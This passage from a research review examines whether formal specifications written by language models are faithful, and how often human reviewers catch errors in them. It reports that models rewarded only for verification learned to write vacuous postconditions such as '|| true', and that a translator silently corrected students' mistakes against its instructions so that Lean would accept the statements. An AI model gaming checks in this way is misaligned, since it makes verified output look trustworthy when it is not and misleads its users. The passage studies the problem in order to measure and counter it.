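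Finally, a model can copy the postcondition from the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied contracts in ACSL, a language for annotating C programs, which a tool called Frama-C verifies. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at each step. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the contract above this function (names changed):

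```
/*@ requires 0 <= k <= 32768; assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result == 2*k*(k-1)+1; */
int count_cells(int k) { return 2*k*(k-1)+1; }
```

The formula is right, but if the programmer had forgotten the final `+1`, a contract copied the same way would have verified just as easily. When GPT-5.5 also had the English requirement, it defined the count recursively, as the English does, and Frama-C couldn't complete the proof. A pipeline that keeps whatever verifies would therefore keep the copy and discard the more independent specification.

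### Two rates from human reading

Vericoding means generating code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of them machine-translated from English or another formal language. After running models on the tasks, they read five randomly chosen successful outputs for each combination of language and data source. Roughly 9% of the specifications in this sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

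These figures are rough. Five outputs per combination make at most about 125 in total, and because large and small sources contributed equal numbers, the percentages don't estimate the share of bad specifications in the whole collection. Reading only the successful outputs probably raises the share of weak specifications, which are easier to satisfy. But a language-model judge had already compared the translations with their sources, which presumably removed some of the worst. Some weak specifications came from the original human-written collections rather than from models. Bursuc and colleagues found many weak specifications in Verus, which they attribute to translation. In Dafny they reported no problem beyond redundant lemmas, though they also mention that models gave trivial solutions where Dafny specifications were weak.

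Faria and colleagues got a much better result. They removed the contracts and proof annotations from 110 Dafny programs and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write new ones from the code and its English comments. They then compared the new contracts by hand with expert ones and judged 106 of the 110 (96.4%) logically equivalent.

This rate is for specifications that had already passed a demanding filter. Each program came with test assertions, such as "searching this array for 2 returns 1", and Dafny had to prove each assertion from the contract alone. A contract that allows −2 as an answer fails that check. The models could retry up to nine times after seeing the errors, and 108 of the 110 programs had passed both the verifier and the tests before anyone compared the contracts. Faria and colleagues also read 165 failed attempts, and in 7 of them the body verified against a contract too weak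 to prove the test assertions.

All four contracts that differed from the expert versions followed the code where it departed from the English. One had an unnecessarily strong postcondition. The other three left out a precondition, such as the requirement that an array not be empty, where the code handled the extra inputs safely. These three don't match the English, but they are stronger than intended and wouldn't accept an incorrect program.

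### Strength measured by proof

A verifier can compare two specifications with each other. Yan and colleagues score a generated contract against a reference by asking Dafny to prove two implications:

- the reference precondition implies the generated precondition, so the new contract covers at least the same inputs;
- for those inputs, the generated postcondition implies the reference postcondition, so the new contract guarantees at least as much.

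They introduced this check because their models had learned to write empty specifications. When the reward in training depended only on compiling and verifying, models produced postconditions such as `|rpn| >= 0`, which merely says that a list's length isn't negative, and conditions ending in `|| true`. The scores of their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, show the effect:

| Training | Verified | Verified and at least as strong as the reference |
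|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Plus reward for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Plus reward for strength as well | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification added 30 points to the share that verified and only 3 to the share that were strong enough.

They then analysed 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the strength reward. Of these failures, 60 (52%) were weak specifications, 51 didn't verify, and 4 were trivial. The share of all outputs is more useful than the share of failures. Of all the model's outputs, 73.4% verified and 42.0% also matched or exceeded the reference, so about 31% verified but fell short of it.

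However, "weak" here means failing a comparison with another machine-written specification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications from the code, and nobody annotated them individually. One output counted as weak is for a program that handles weather readings. The reference requires every reading to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in Celsius and makes no sense as a limit for humidity or pressure. The model's version more sensibly requires humidity and pressure to be non-negative, but it fails the comparison because the reference allows negative humidity. The 60 also include cases where the comparison failed to parse.

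### Specifications for buggy C programs

For a correct program, a faithful specification and one copied from the code can both verify. To tell them apart, Wang and colleagues collected 903 incorrect human-written solutions to programming-contest problems. They gave three models each solution and its English requirement, without saying that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should fail to verify against this code, so any that verifies has missed a bug. They call such a specification "misled" if it follows the faulty code and "weak" if it is too loose to expose the fault.

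| Model | Well-formed specifications | Verified on buggy code | Misled | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (17%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13%) | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (5%) | 27 | 6 |

The totals are low partly because the proofs are hard. Frama-C rarely completes a proof about loops, whatever the specification. On correct programs with nested loops, it verified only 6 of 516 attempts from the same kind of input. For buggy programs without loops, where proofs are easier, it verified 127 of 535 well-formed specifications (24%), compared with 5% for those with loops. In another 368 cases, verification failed, but run-time checks showed that the specification accepted most of the wrong outputs tested. A better prover might well have verified some of these.

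The split between misled and weak is less certain than the total. To classify a specification, a tool checks it while the buggy program runs on up to 40 test cases, and the specification counts as misled if it stops enough of those runs. But once Frama-C has proved that a program meets its contract, a run should violate the contract only through the precondition, so a postcondition copied exactly from the code would seem to count as weak under the published criteria. Human readers labelled 48 specifications in a sample of 150 as misled and 27 as weak, which supports the claim that misled specifications are more common. Their labels agreed only moderately with the automatic ones, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

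### Verus-SpecGym

Agarwal and colleagues test specifications without a reference or a human reader. Their benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. For each, a model reads the English problem and fills in two Verus functions: `pre_spec`, which should be true exactly for valid inputs, and `post_spec`, which should be true exactly when an output is correct for its input. The model can use Verus, a command line and three sample tests, within limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes.

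Verus specifications are logical conditions and don't normally run. For each test, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If neither proof succeeds, it compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. Agarwal and colleagues extended an existing Verus feature, `exec_spec`, to compile specifications that use sets, maps and conditions over several variables, as long as each variable has a limited range.

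The official Codeforces tests supply valid inputs with correct outputs, which a specification should accept. Cases that it should reject come mostly from "hacks". On Codeforces, a competitor can try to break someone else's solution by submitting an awkward input. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, `pre_spec` should reject it. If the input is valid and the solution gives a wrong answer, `post_spec` should reject that answer. An average problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones. (VeriAct, which Misu, Ma and Lopes released in 2026, also tests preconditions and postconditions in both directions. Agarwal and colleagues list it as working on Java and not starting from English descriptions, so it doesn't measure the step from English to specification.)

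| Model | Accepts every valid case | Also rejects every invalid case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

These models date from the first half of 2026, and the newest ones probably do better. The gap between the columns is the share of specifications that pass on valid examples but allow something they shouldn't. For GPT-5.3-Codex the gap is 19 points, so a test suite without hacks would have missed nearly half of its failures.

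Not every failure is a misformalization. Many of the open models' specifications didn't compile, and nobody would mistake those for finished work. GPT-5.3-Codex produced 527 specifications that compiled, of which 191 (36%) failed at least one test. That 36% is closer to what a human auditor would face, and it is probably an underestimate, because a failed test demonstrates an error while a clean record doesn't rule one out. (The same model, acting as a judge, approved about a quarter of the 191.)

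Some of the errors are easy to miss. One problem requires pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote `(p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0)`, which only rules out pairs where both numbers are even, so 3 and 6 pass. Another problem requires four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. The same model defined a helper function, `score_leq`, to compare those ratios but never used it, so the specification accepts any rectangle the sticks can form. A reader who skims the file will still see a function for the missing condition.

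Some preconditions were also incomplete. One problem guarantees that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both checked the coordinates of each rectangle but left out this guarantee. As with the missing `|s| > 0` in the "largest element" contract, people tend to discover this omission when they try to verify a program. Gemini also wrote a postcondition so complicated that it rejected correct answers, on a problem where Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler description.

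Results also varied from run to run. Over three runs, GPT-5.3-Codex specified 75.6% of the problems correctly at least once, but only 34.8% all three times.

To test whether the models failed because they misunderstood the problems, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to solve in Python the problems it had specified wrongly. They could score the solutions fairly only where each input has a single correct output, which left 187 problems. The model solved 153 of them (82%). They ran this comparison on only one model, and some of the 187 specifications may have failed just because they didn't compile. Even so, the fact that a model can write a working program is poor evidence that it can also state what the program should do.

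## How many errors got past the people who built formal datasets?

Audits of published collections of formal statements provide evidence about human review. People wrote or approved the statements, and researchers relied on them, sometimes for years, before auditors counted the mistakes. These counts include only the errors that remained after review, so they are related to the reviewers' detection rate but don't measure it directly.

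### ProofNet

ProofNet pairs 371 undergraduate textbook exercises with human-written Lean statements. It was released for Lean 3 in 2023, and other people then ported it to Lean 4. In *ProofNet fix*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Poiroux (2024) estimated that more than 25% of the statements in the ports differed in meaning from their exercises, and that many of the errors were already in the Lean 3 original. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reported the finished audit, which found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%). The ports kept the Lean 3 code almost unchanged, so the people who made them probably hadn't compared each statement with its exercise.

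Later auditors found more errors. For *ReForm* (2025), which trains models to criticise and revise their own translations, experts in mathematics and Lean checked statements against their sources and found semantic errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written statements. The 2026 audit *Ground False* examined 367 ProofNet statements and judged 204 (56%) unfaithful. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, and the other 100 differed from the exercise without being false.

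Part of the difference comes from method. Poiroux's team corrected the entries by hand, and Poiroux had warned the forum that a non-expert in Lean or Mathlib could have overlooked errors or introduced new ones. The pipeline in *Ground False* combined human review with a language-model judge. It also checked in Lean whether each statement was provable, and a disproof reveals an error even if every reader missed it.

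The auditors also applied different standards. The 104 false statements leave little room for disagreement, but whether the other 100 are unfaithful depends on how strictly the auditor reads, and *Ground False* describes such judgments as subjective. The auditors may not even have read the same Lean code, because ProofNet circulates in several ports and at least one corrected version.

If the first and last audits had covered the same code and applied the same standard, the first would have found at most 118 of 204 errors (58%), even though its auditors were looking for errors.

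### miniF2F

The figures for miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, vary even more. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the Lean and English versions of every problem by hand. They report discrepancies in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Yet the experts who labelled statements for *ReForm* found semantic errors in only 16.4% of miniF2F, or about 80 problems.

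Both results can be right, because Ospanov and colleagues asked whether a judge at a mathematical olympiad would give full credit for a proof of the Lean statement. In many competition problems the contestant must find a number, but the Lean version often states the number and requires only a proof that it is correct. Other Lean versions drop the multiple-choice options, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative numbers where the problem covers all real numbers. A reviewer who checks whether a statement is a true and reasonable rendering of the mathematics would accept some of these. The audit also covers mistakes in the English, such as a wrong answer printed after the problem, and those aren't misformalizations.

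By the strictest definition of an error, Ospanov and colleagues found 16 problems in miniF2F (about 3%) that nobody could prove as stated. An earlier team had reported fixing 5 unprovable theorems in the same dataset. The error rate for miniF2F is therefore about 3%, 16% or more than 50%, depending on what counts as an error.

### Other collections

*Ground False* applied its pipeline to six more benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of their statements were unfaithful. It attributes the spread mainly to how carefully each benchmark's makers had curated it. The same pipeline produced all of these rates, so differences in method can't explain much of the range. The error rate in one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

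Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers certified 398 faults mechanically, without human judgment (one passage of their paper says 399). They ran the checkers on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems in all, so the certified faults come to roughly 4%. Several of the versions are copies or subsets of the same collection, and a fault is counted once for each version it appears in, so 4% isn't the error rate for distinct problems. The checkers also miss most kinds of misformalization. By comparison, *Ground False* found that 28% of the ProofNet statements it examined were false.

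### Rechecking the reviewers' labels

Two follow-up audits come closer to measuring how often people catch errors, because in both, people checked individual statements that someone else had already marked as right or wrong.

ProofNetVerif is a set of 3,752 statements that language models wrote for ProofNet exercises. Poiroux and colleagues labelled each one by hand and went over it twice to reduce mistakes. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) then reviewed part of this set. Of the 471 test statements that people had accepted and that still compiled, they reclassified 102 as wrong. A language model and two automated equivalence checks picked out the suspicious cases, and a person made every final decision.

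Li and colleagues attribute at least eight of those 102 changes to a different standard, not to errors in the labels. Poiroux's team had asked whether a statement matched the English, while Li's team asked whether it made the same claim as a reference formalization. For example, one exercise in Rudin's analysis textbook is about ordered sets, which for Rudin are totally ordered. Four model-written statements assumed a total order, but the reference covers partial orders, so Li's team marked all four as non-equivalent.

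Others are plain mistakes. Two accepted statements say that a certain infinite product of intervals is not locally compact, although it is compact in the topology they specify. *ProofPatch* (2026), a tool for reviewing Lean statements, found two more accepted statements that are false when n = 0.

The second follow-up, *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), rechecked 300 of the 859 labelled items in ConsistencyCheck, the benchmark that came out of the *ReForm* annotation. The experts had labelled half of the 300 consistent and half inconsistent. *Fyan* changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent and none the other way.

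If the later verdicts are correct, the original reviewers' detection rates follow directly:

| | Wrong, by the later verdict | Marked wrong at first | Detection rate | Wrong among those accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNetVerif test set | 934 | 832 | 89% | 102 of 471 (22%) |
| ConsistencyCheck sample | 206 | 150 | 73% | 56 of 150 (37%) |

The reviewers of ProofNetVerif caught about nine in ten wrong statements, but more than a fifth of those they accepted were wrong, because 72% of all the statements were wrong to begin with. Models from 2024 or earlier wrote the statements, so many of the errors were probably crude, and equally skilled reviewers might catch a smaller share of a current model's errors.

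Both detection rates have weaknesses. Li and colleagues didn't revisit the 832 statements that people had rejected, so the 89% figure depends on all of those rejections being right. Zhao and colleagues rechecked everything in their sample, but they chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected items, and a different mix would have changed the 73% figure. No verdict moved from inconsistent to consistent, which is also suspicious. Careless reviewers who let errors through could produce that pattern, but so could a stricter second reader. Zhao's team also had a stake in the result, since the new labels turned 29 of their own tool's 39 apparent false alarms into correct detections.

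### AnnalsChallenge

AnnalsChallenge contained errors despite the care taken to build it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) describes how a team based mainly at Imperial College London, including Kevin Buzzard, spent ten months writing the dataset's 50 Lean statements by hand. Each is the main result of a paper published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading pure mathematics journal.

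The team first rated all 207 papers from the period by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, and started with the easiest. For 36 of the 50, Mathlib already had every definition they needed. When a definition was missing, they usually added it to Mathlib and rarely wrote one just for the dataset.

The group then reviewed each statement in depth, looking for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses, inconsistencies with the paper and misreadings of it. Its members had experience with Lean and expertise in a range of mathematical fields. When a theorem in a paper seemed to lack a hypothesis, the group wrote to the paper's authors to ask what they had meant.

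Only after this did they bring in AI. They ran three audits on every file, first with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then with Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt asked for subtle errors in the statement and in any definition it relied on, and it encouraged the model to try special cases and to look for easy proofs or disproofs. People then reviewed what the models had found:

| Outcome of the AI audits | Papers |
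|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| An assumption missing from the published paper, without which the theorem is false | 7 |
| A mistake in the formalization | 11 |

So 22% of the statements still contained a mistake after experts had written and reviewed them. The seven gaps in the papers are separate from these mistakes, and Browning and colleagues call nearly all of them trivial. In one, an inequality bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. Another theorem fails for polynomials in zero variables. The papers' authors had missed these gaps too, and presumably so had the journal's referees.

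The team fixed everything before release, and nobody had reported another misformalization by the time the paper appeared. By 2 October 2026, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs are good evidence that the 40 statements are true, though some could still be too weak.

### Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures*, the collection centred on open research problems, has many more contributors. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution. Before the public release, six outside experts, including Buzzard and the mathematician Johan Commelin, audited the general setup and the initial problems. Contributors also prove small test lemmas about new definitions to check that the definitions behave as expected. More recently, reviewers have used language models to compare statements with their sources, and the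 maintainers run an automated prover on submissions before accepting them.

Hundreds of errors got through anyway. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 fixed misformalizations and Browning and colleagues report 511, but the lower count is older. It was already in a version of *Formal Conjectures* that counted 2,615 statements, and it stayed the same in a later version that counts 7,559. The 511 are the fixes that the maintainers had merged by 2 October 2026.

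The two recent statement counts, 7,559 and 3,604, are harder to reconcile. The larger one includes 2,144 test lemmas and 608 supporting lemmas, which the project's website hides by default. Without them, 4,807 statements remain, still more than the 3,604 that Browning's team counted on 2 October. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to growth, since the collection was expanding fast and the larger count dates from the end of October or later. The counting methods may also have differed.

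The ratio of 511 to 3,604, or 14%, isn't the share of statements that were wrong when reviewers approved them, because one fix can correct several statements and one statement can need several fixes. A conjecture in graph theory needed at least four rounds of changes. The first replaced "subgraph" with "induced subgraph", and later ones dealt with a misplaced quantifier and a wrong inequality about the number of vertices. Whoever made the first repair had apparently examined the statement closely and still left other mistakes in it. Many statements are also so new that few people have had a chance to find errors in them.

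A better estimate comes from a fixed set of 100 statements that the maintainers drew from everything except the open problems. After release, they audited the whole set, using the fixes made since then and manual and model-assisted checks. They found 14 unfaithful statements and describe this as a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were too weak.

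This is also 14%, by coincidence. The set includes 43 test and supporting lemmas. Nearly all lemmas of this type in the full repository have proofs, so the error rate for research problems may well be higher. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, their error rate would be about 25%, close to the rate in AnnalsChallenge.

### From remaining errors to a detection rate

To turn a count of remaining errors into a detection rate, one has to know how many errors there were before review. Let *p* be the share of statements that were wrong before review and *q* the share still wrong afterwards. If reviewers repair every wrong statement they catch, and introduce no new errors, then the detection rate is

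*D* = 1 − *q*/*p*.

For AnnalsChallenge, *q* is 22%, counting only formalization mistakes. The manual review caught no errors if 22% of the first drafts were wrong, and half the errors if 44% were wrong. Nobody outside the team knows which is closer, because *p* is unknown, as it is for the other collections.

The formula does cap *D* at 1 − *q*, though, since *p* can't exceed 100%. Even if every first draft in AnnalsChallenge had been wrong, the manual review would have fully repaired at most 39 of the 50, a detection rate of 78%. If the Lean statements also copied the seven gaps in the papers, and those count as misses, the ceiling is 64%. For ProofNet, the ceiling is 44% by the standard of *Ground False*, assuming that the audited statements had been reviewed at all. The real rates are probably well below these ceilings, since experts don't get every draft wrong.

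The effort behind these figures differed greatly. A specialist team spent months on 50 statements for AnnalsChallenge, while the people who ported ProofNet to Lean 4 may only have wanted the code to compile. If they caught few errors, that would reflect their priorities more than a careful reader's ability to find errors.

It also matters who wrote the statements. Humans wrote those in AnnalsChallenge and the original ProofNet, and in AnnalsChallenge the same team also reviewed them. People who misunderstand a definition while writing are likely to misunderstand it again while checking. Someone auditing a model's output has not made the mistake personally, but may have spent much less time with the source. Of the evidence here, the ProofNetVerif labels are the closest match to such an audit, because people were judging statements that models had written.

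*M2F* (2026), a system that translates whole textbooks and papers into Lean, is a rare case in which the builders reported the result of a pre-release review. A human expert compared every machine-written theorem that served as a proof target in the textbook collections with its source passage and found that none needed a change. This result doesn't show whether the expert could catch errors, because it would be the same if the model had made none or if the expert had missed them all.

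## How often do people detect a wrong specification in controlled studies?

A controlled study can measure the detection rate directly, unlike an audit of a published dataset, because the researchers know in advance which statements are wrong. Only a few controlled studies exist. In the one closest to auditing a specification, programmers caught about half of the wrong specifications. Students who checked formal versions of their own proof steps did much better.

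### Judging postconditions written by a model

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant reviewed ten short functions. For each one, they saw the documentation, the code and a postcondition that a language model had written as a Python `assert`. An `assert` raises an error when its condition is false. Participants had to assume that the code was right and decide whether the postcondition described it correctly.

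The study used 26 functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Three researchers independently checked the correct/incorrect labels.

Participants rejected 49.0% of the incorrect postconditions and 26.1% of the correct ones. This is slightly better than random guessing, which would reject half of each. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

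They did worst on a function called `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. With the names changed, the incorrect postcondition was:

```
assert result == sorted([v for v in a
    if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

Suppose `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4]. The right result is [1]. The postcondition goes through `a` and keeps both 1s, because 1 is in `b` and occurs once in the result, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and rejects the right answer. The condition `result.count(v) == 1` only checks that the result has no repeats, though it looks as if it removes them. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition rejected it. The two examples in the function's documentation wouldn't have helped, because neither has a repeated element in the first list and the postcondition holds for both.

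The correct postcondition for the same function, which 92% accepted, was:

```
assert all(v in a and v in b for v in result) \
    and result == sorted(set(result))
```

This postcondition is too weak because an empty result satisfies it for any two lists. Testing exposed the same gap in the Dafny contract for common elements. Kaufman and Murali count a postcondition as correct if it never rejects a right answer, even if it also accepts wrong ones. The 49% is therefore a detection rate only for postconditions that reject something they should accept, which a verifier would often expose anyway.

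Participants separately rated how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. For correct postconditions, these ratings rose with the share of artificial bugs that the postcondition could catch. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. The correlation was statistically significant, but at 0.18 it is too weak to help much in judging a single postcondition.

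Results varied greatly between functions. Kaufman and Murali list five, the three with the largest gaps between the two rates and the two with the smallest:

| Function | Rejected the incorrect postcondition | Accepted the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10% | 92% |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 77% |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 61% |
| `any_int` | 75% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 18% |

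For `match_parens`, most people rejected both versions, so a tendency to say yes can't explain all the results. `has_close_elements` checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. Its incorrect postcondition was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair with equal values. It therefore rejects the right answer when the only close pair is 2.0 and 2.0.

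Participants took longer to catch an error than to miss one, spending an average of 123 seconds when they rejected an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Kaufman and Murali suggest that refuting a statement may be harder than confirming it, or that people may be biased towards accepting AI output. The experiment can't test the second explanation, a form of automation bias, because it had no human-written postconditions for comparison.

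### Comments, experience and ways of reasoning

The experiment's original purpose was to find out whether plain-English comments help. Some postconditions had no comment, and the rest had one of four kinds. An exact comment meant the same as the postcondition, an under-specified comment left out one of its requirements, an over-specified comment added one, and an incorrect comment did both. For example, the under-specified comment for the correct `common` postcondition omitted the requirement that the result's elements be unique.

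Kaufman and Murali preregistered a prediction that comments would help, but they found no significant improvement, even from exact comments, which participants spent about 20 seconds longer on. Under-specified comments may have done harm. Accuracy fell from 62.7% with no comment to 54.3% with them, while confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The evidence is stronger for the rise in confidence than for the drop in accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037), but this result was not corrected for multiple comparisons, and Kaufman and Murali describe the drop relative to no comment as anecdotal.

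The study also found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. The incorrect postconditions had slightly more complex logic than the correct ones on one of three measures, but this didn't explain the difference in accuracy.

The content of a postcondition mattered more. The odds of a correct judgement roughly doubled when the postcondition contained a type check or an equation between numbers. Conditions of the form "if A then B" and conditions on the elements of a list seemed harder to judge, though both results were borderline. Dafny specifications may therefore be hard to judge, since a single line such as `forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m` contains both.

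To learn how people reach these judgements, Kaufman and Murali had ten more programmers think aloud while they judged the five functions in the table. In 31 of the 50 responses, the programmer first read the English and then used the code to confirm that reading. Many programmers matched each requirement in the documentation to a piece of the postcondition. This worked well for `any_int`, whose incorrect postcondition left out the requirement that the inputs be integers. It is a poor method for `common`, because "in both lists", "sorted" and "unique" all seem to have a counterpart and the fault is in how the pieces combine.

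Some programmers traced data through the postcondition or tried an example that it should accept. Others looked for a counterexample, which is the most decisive method because a single one shows that the postcondition is wrong. Programmers gave a counterexample in 18 of the 29 responses that called a postcondition incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 responses, 7 of which were wrong.

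Participants got 11 of the 50 responses wrong (22%). Results for the same functions in the main experiment imply an error rate of about 44% for the same mix of correct and incorrect postconditions. The group had only ten people, and they always had exact comments, but having to explain each judgement to a researcher may have made them more careful.

### Earlier experiments

People had trouble judging machine-written specifications before language models wrote them. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues tested how well people judge the output of Daikon, a tool that runs a program many times and proposes properties that held on every run. Some of these properties are incorrect because they hold only for the inputs tested. Thirty participants, mostly students, each wrote some properties for one of three Java classes to get to know the program, then judged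 the ones Daikon proposed. On average, they accepted between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect properties, depending on the group and the class, so they detected between about 41% and 74%. An earlier study had called the task "relatively easy". Like Kaufman and Murali, Staats and colleagues found that neither experience nor complexity clearly explained who made mistakes or where.

Experiments with temporal logic come closer to measuring whether people notice that a specification is too weak. Temporal logic describes how events may unfold over time, for example "reach the flag within 30 steps and never come next to an opponent". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to check specifications for a robot that plays capture the flag on a grid. The robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding opponents that never move. For each of 30 specifications,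 participants chose one of three answers:

- every plan that meets the specification wins;
- no plan can meet it;
- some plan that meets it loses.

The last answer describes a specification that is too weak.

Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three options. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed a loss. The error rate on the latter slightly exaggerates the problem for an auditor, because participants who rejected a specification for the wrong reason also counted as wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. They found a similar weakness when they reanalysed data from another team, whose participants were all students or researchers with some training in temporal logic.

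Siu and colleagues showed participants the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, though participants preferred the English. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to score somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Researchers often say such specifications are easy for people to interpret. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

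Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants judged specifications for a similar game and had only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Some had to draw three winning paths for the robot that the specification allowed before answering "valid", or one losing path that it allowed before answering "invalid". One group also had software that checked whether each path obeyed the specification.

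The control group, which drew no paths, averaged 62%. Participants who drew paths averaged 66% without the software and 67% with it. The differences were not significant, and drawing roughly doubled the time spent. Three winning paths can't show that a specification excludes losing ones. One participant more usefully imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught, which amounts to looking directly for the loophole.

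### Students checking their own proofs

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system for students in an undergraduate linear algebra course who couldn't write Lean proofs. A student types or photographs a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The system splits it into small steps, translates each claim into Lean and tries to prove it. Next to each original step, it also shows a back-translation, which is an English version of the Lean statement. The model that writes the back-translation receives the Lean code but not the student's proof, so it can't repeat the student's words.

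In 23 individual sessions, students submitted 137 proofs. After each round of feedback, a researcher asked whether each back-translation represented what the student had meant. Two researchers who knew the course made the same judgment, and the course instructor settled their disagreements. The students flagged 83% of the steps that these experts judged unfaithful and 13% of those the experts judged faithful.

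The 83% is based on very few errors. The experts found 40 unfaithful steps, 18 among the 1,038 mathematically correct steps and 22 among the 117 incorrect ones. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of these 40 the students judged. If the students judged all of them, they missed seven. But the paper describes only three misses, which would fit 83% if the students judged about 18. Even if they judged all 40 and the steps were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 91%.

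The most clearly described cause, which accounts for 12 of the unfaithful steps, is that the translation program kept revising its statement until Lean accepted it, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake despite an instruction to preserve it. For example, if a student forgets to transpose a matrix and so multiplies two matrices whose dimensions don't match, Lean rejects the product as ill-formed, and the program puts the transpose back. This helps explain why nearly a fifth of the incorrect steps were unfaithful, compared with less than 2% of the correct ones.

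In other cases, the student had written something vague or trivial, and the system turned it into a stronger claim. The back-translation was wrong in four cases, and in three of these the Lean statement was wrong too.

Students often noticed the silent repairs. In 11 rounds of revision, they found their own mistake because the back-translation differed from what they had written. The three misses that Guo and colleagues describe usually happened when the system had proved the unfaithful version and marked the step green. The students had turned to the steps with error messages instead, and all three misses led to a wasted revision. Students had to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step before handing in a proof, but they usually left this check until every step was green.

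At the end of each session, the researchers invited the student to read some of the Lean code, with a short introduction to the syntax. Reading it added nothing useful for 20 of the 23 students. One student learned from a comment in the code that a step was true only because both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind.

### Why the students did better

The students knew what the formal statement was supposed to mean because they had just written the original, whereas the programmers first had to work out a stranger's intention from the documentation. Unlike the programmers, the students were also the best authority on the intended meaning, so some of their disagreements with the experts may have been the experts' mistakes.

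The students also read short English sentences, while the programmers read Python expressions. But plain language alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because neither the comments in Kaufman and Murali's experiment nor the English versions in Siu and colleagues' experiment made people more accurate.

Prompting participants to explain their answers may have helped more. A researcher asked the students about every back-translation. The think-aloud programmers also had to explain each answer, and they made about half as many errors as expected from the main experiment.

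The errors also differed. A reader can see a restored transpose by comparing two short lines, while the fault in `common` appears only for an unusual input. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

Real audits often combine features of both studies. Developers who ask a model for a Dafny contract know what they want, but they must read code, and nobody prompts them to check each line. Outside auditors and regulators must also work out what somebody else intended, so the programmers' result is probably the better guide for them.

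### Studies that collected ratings

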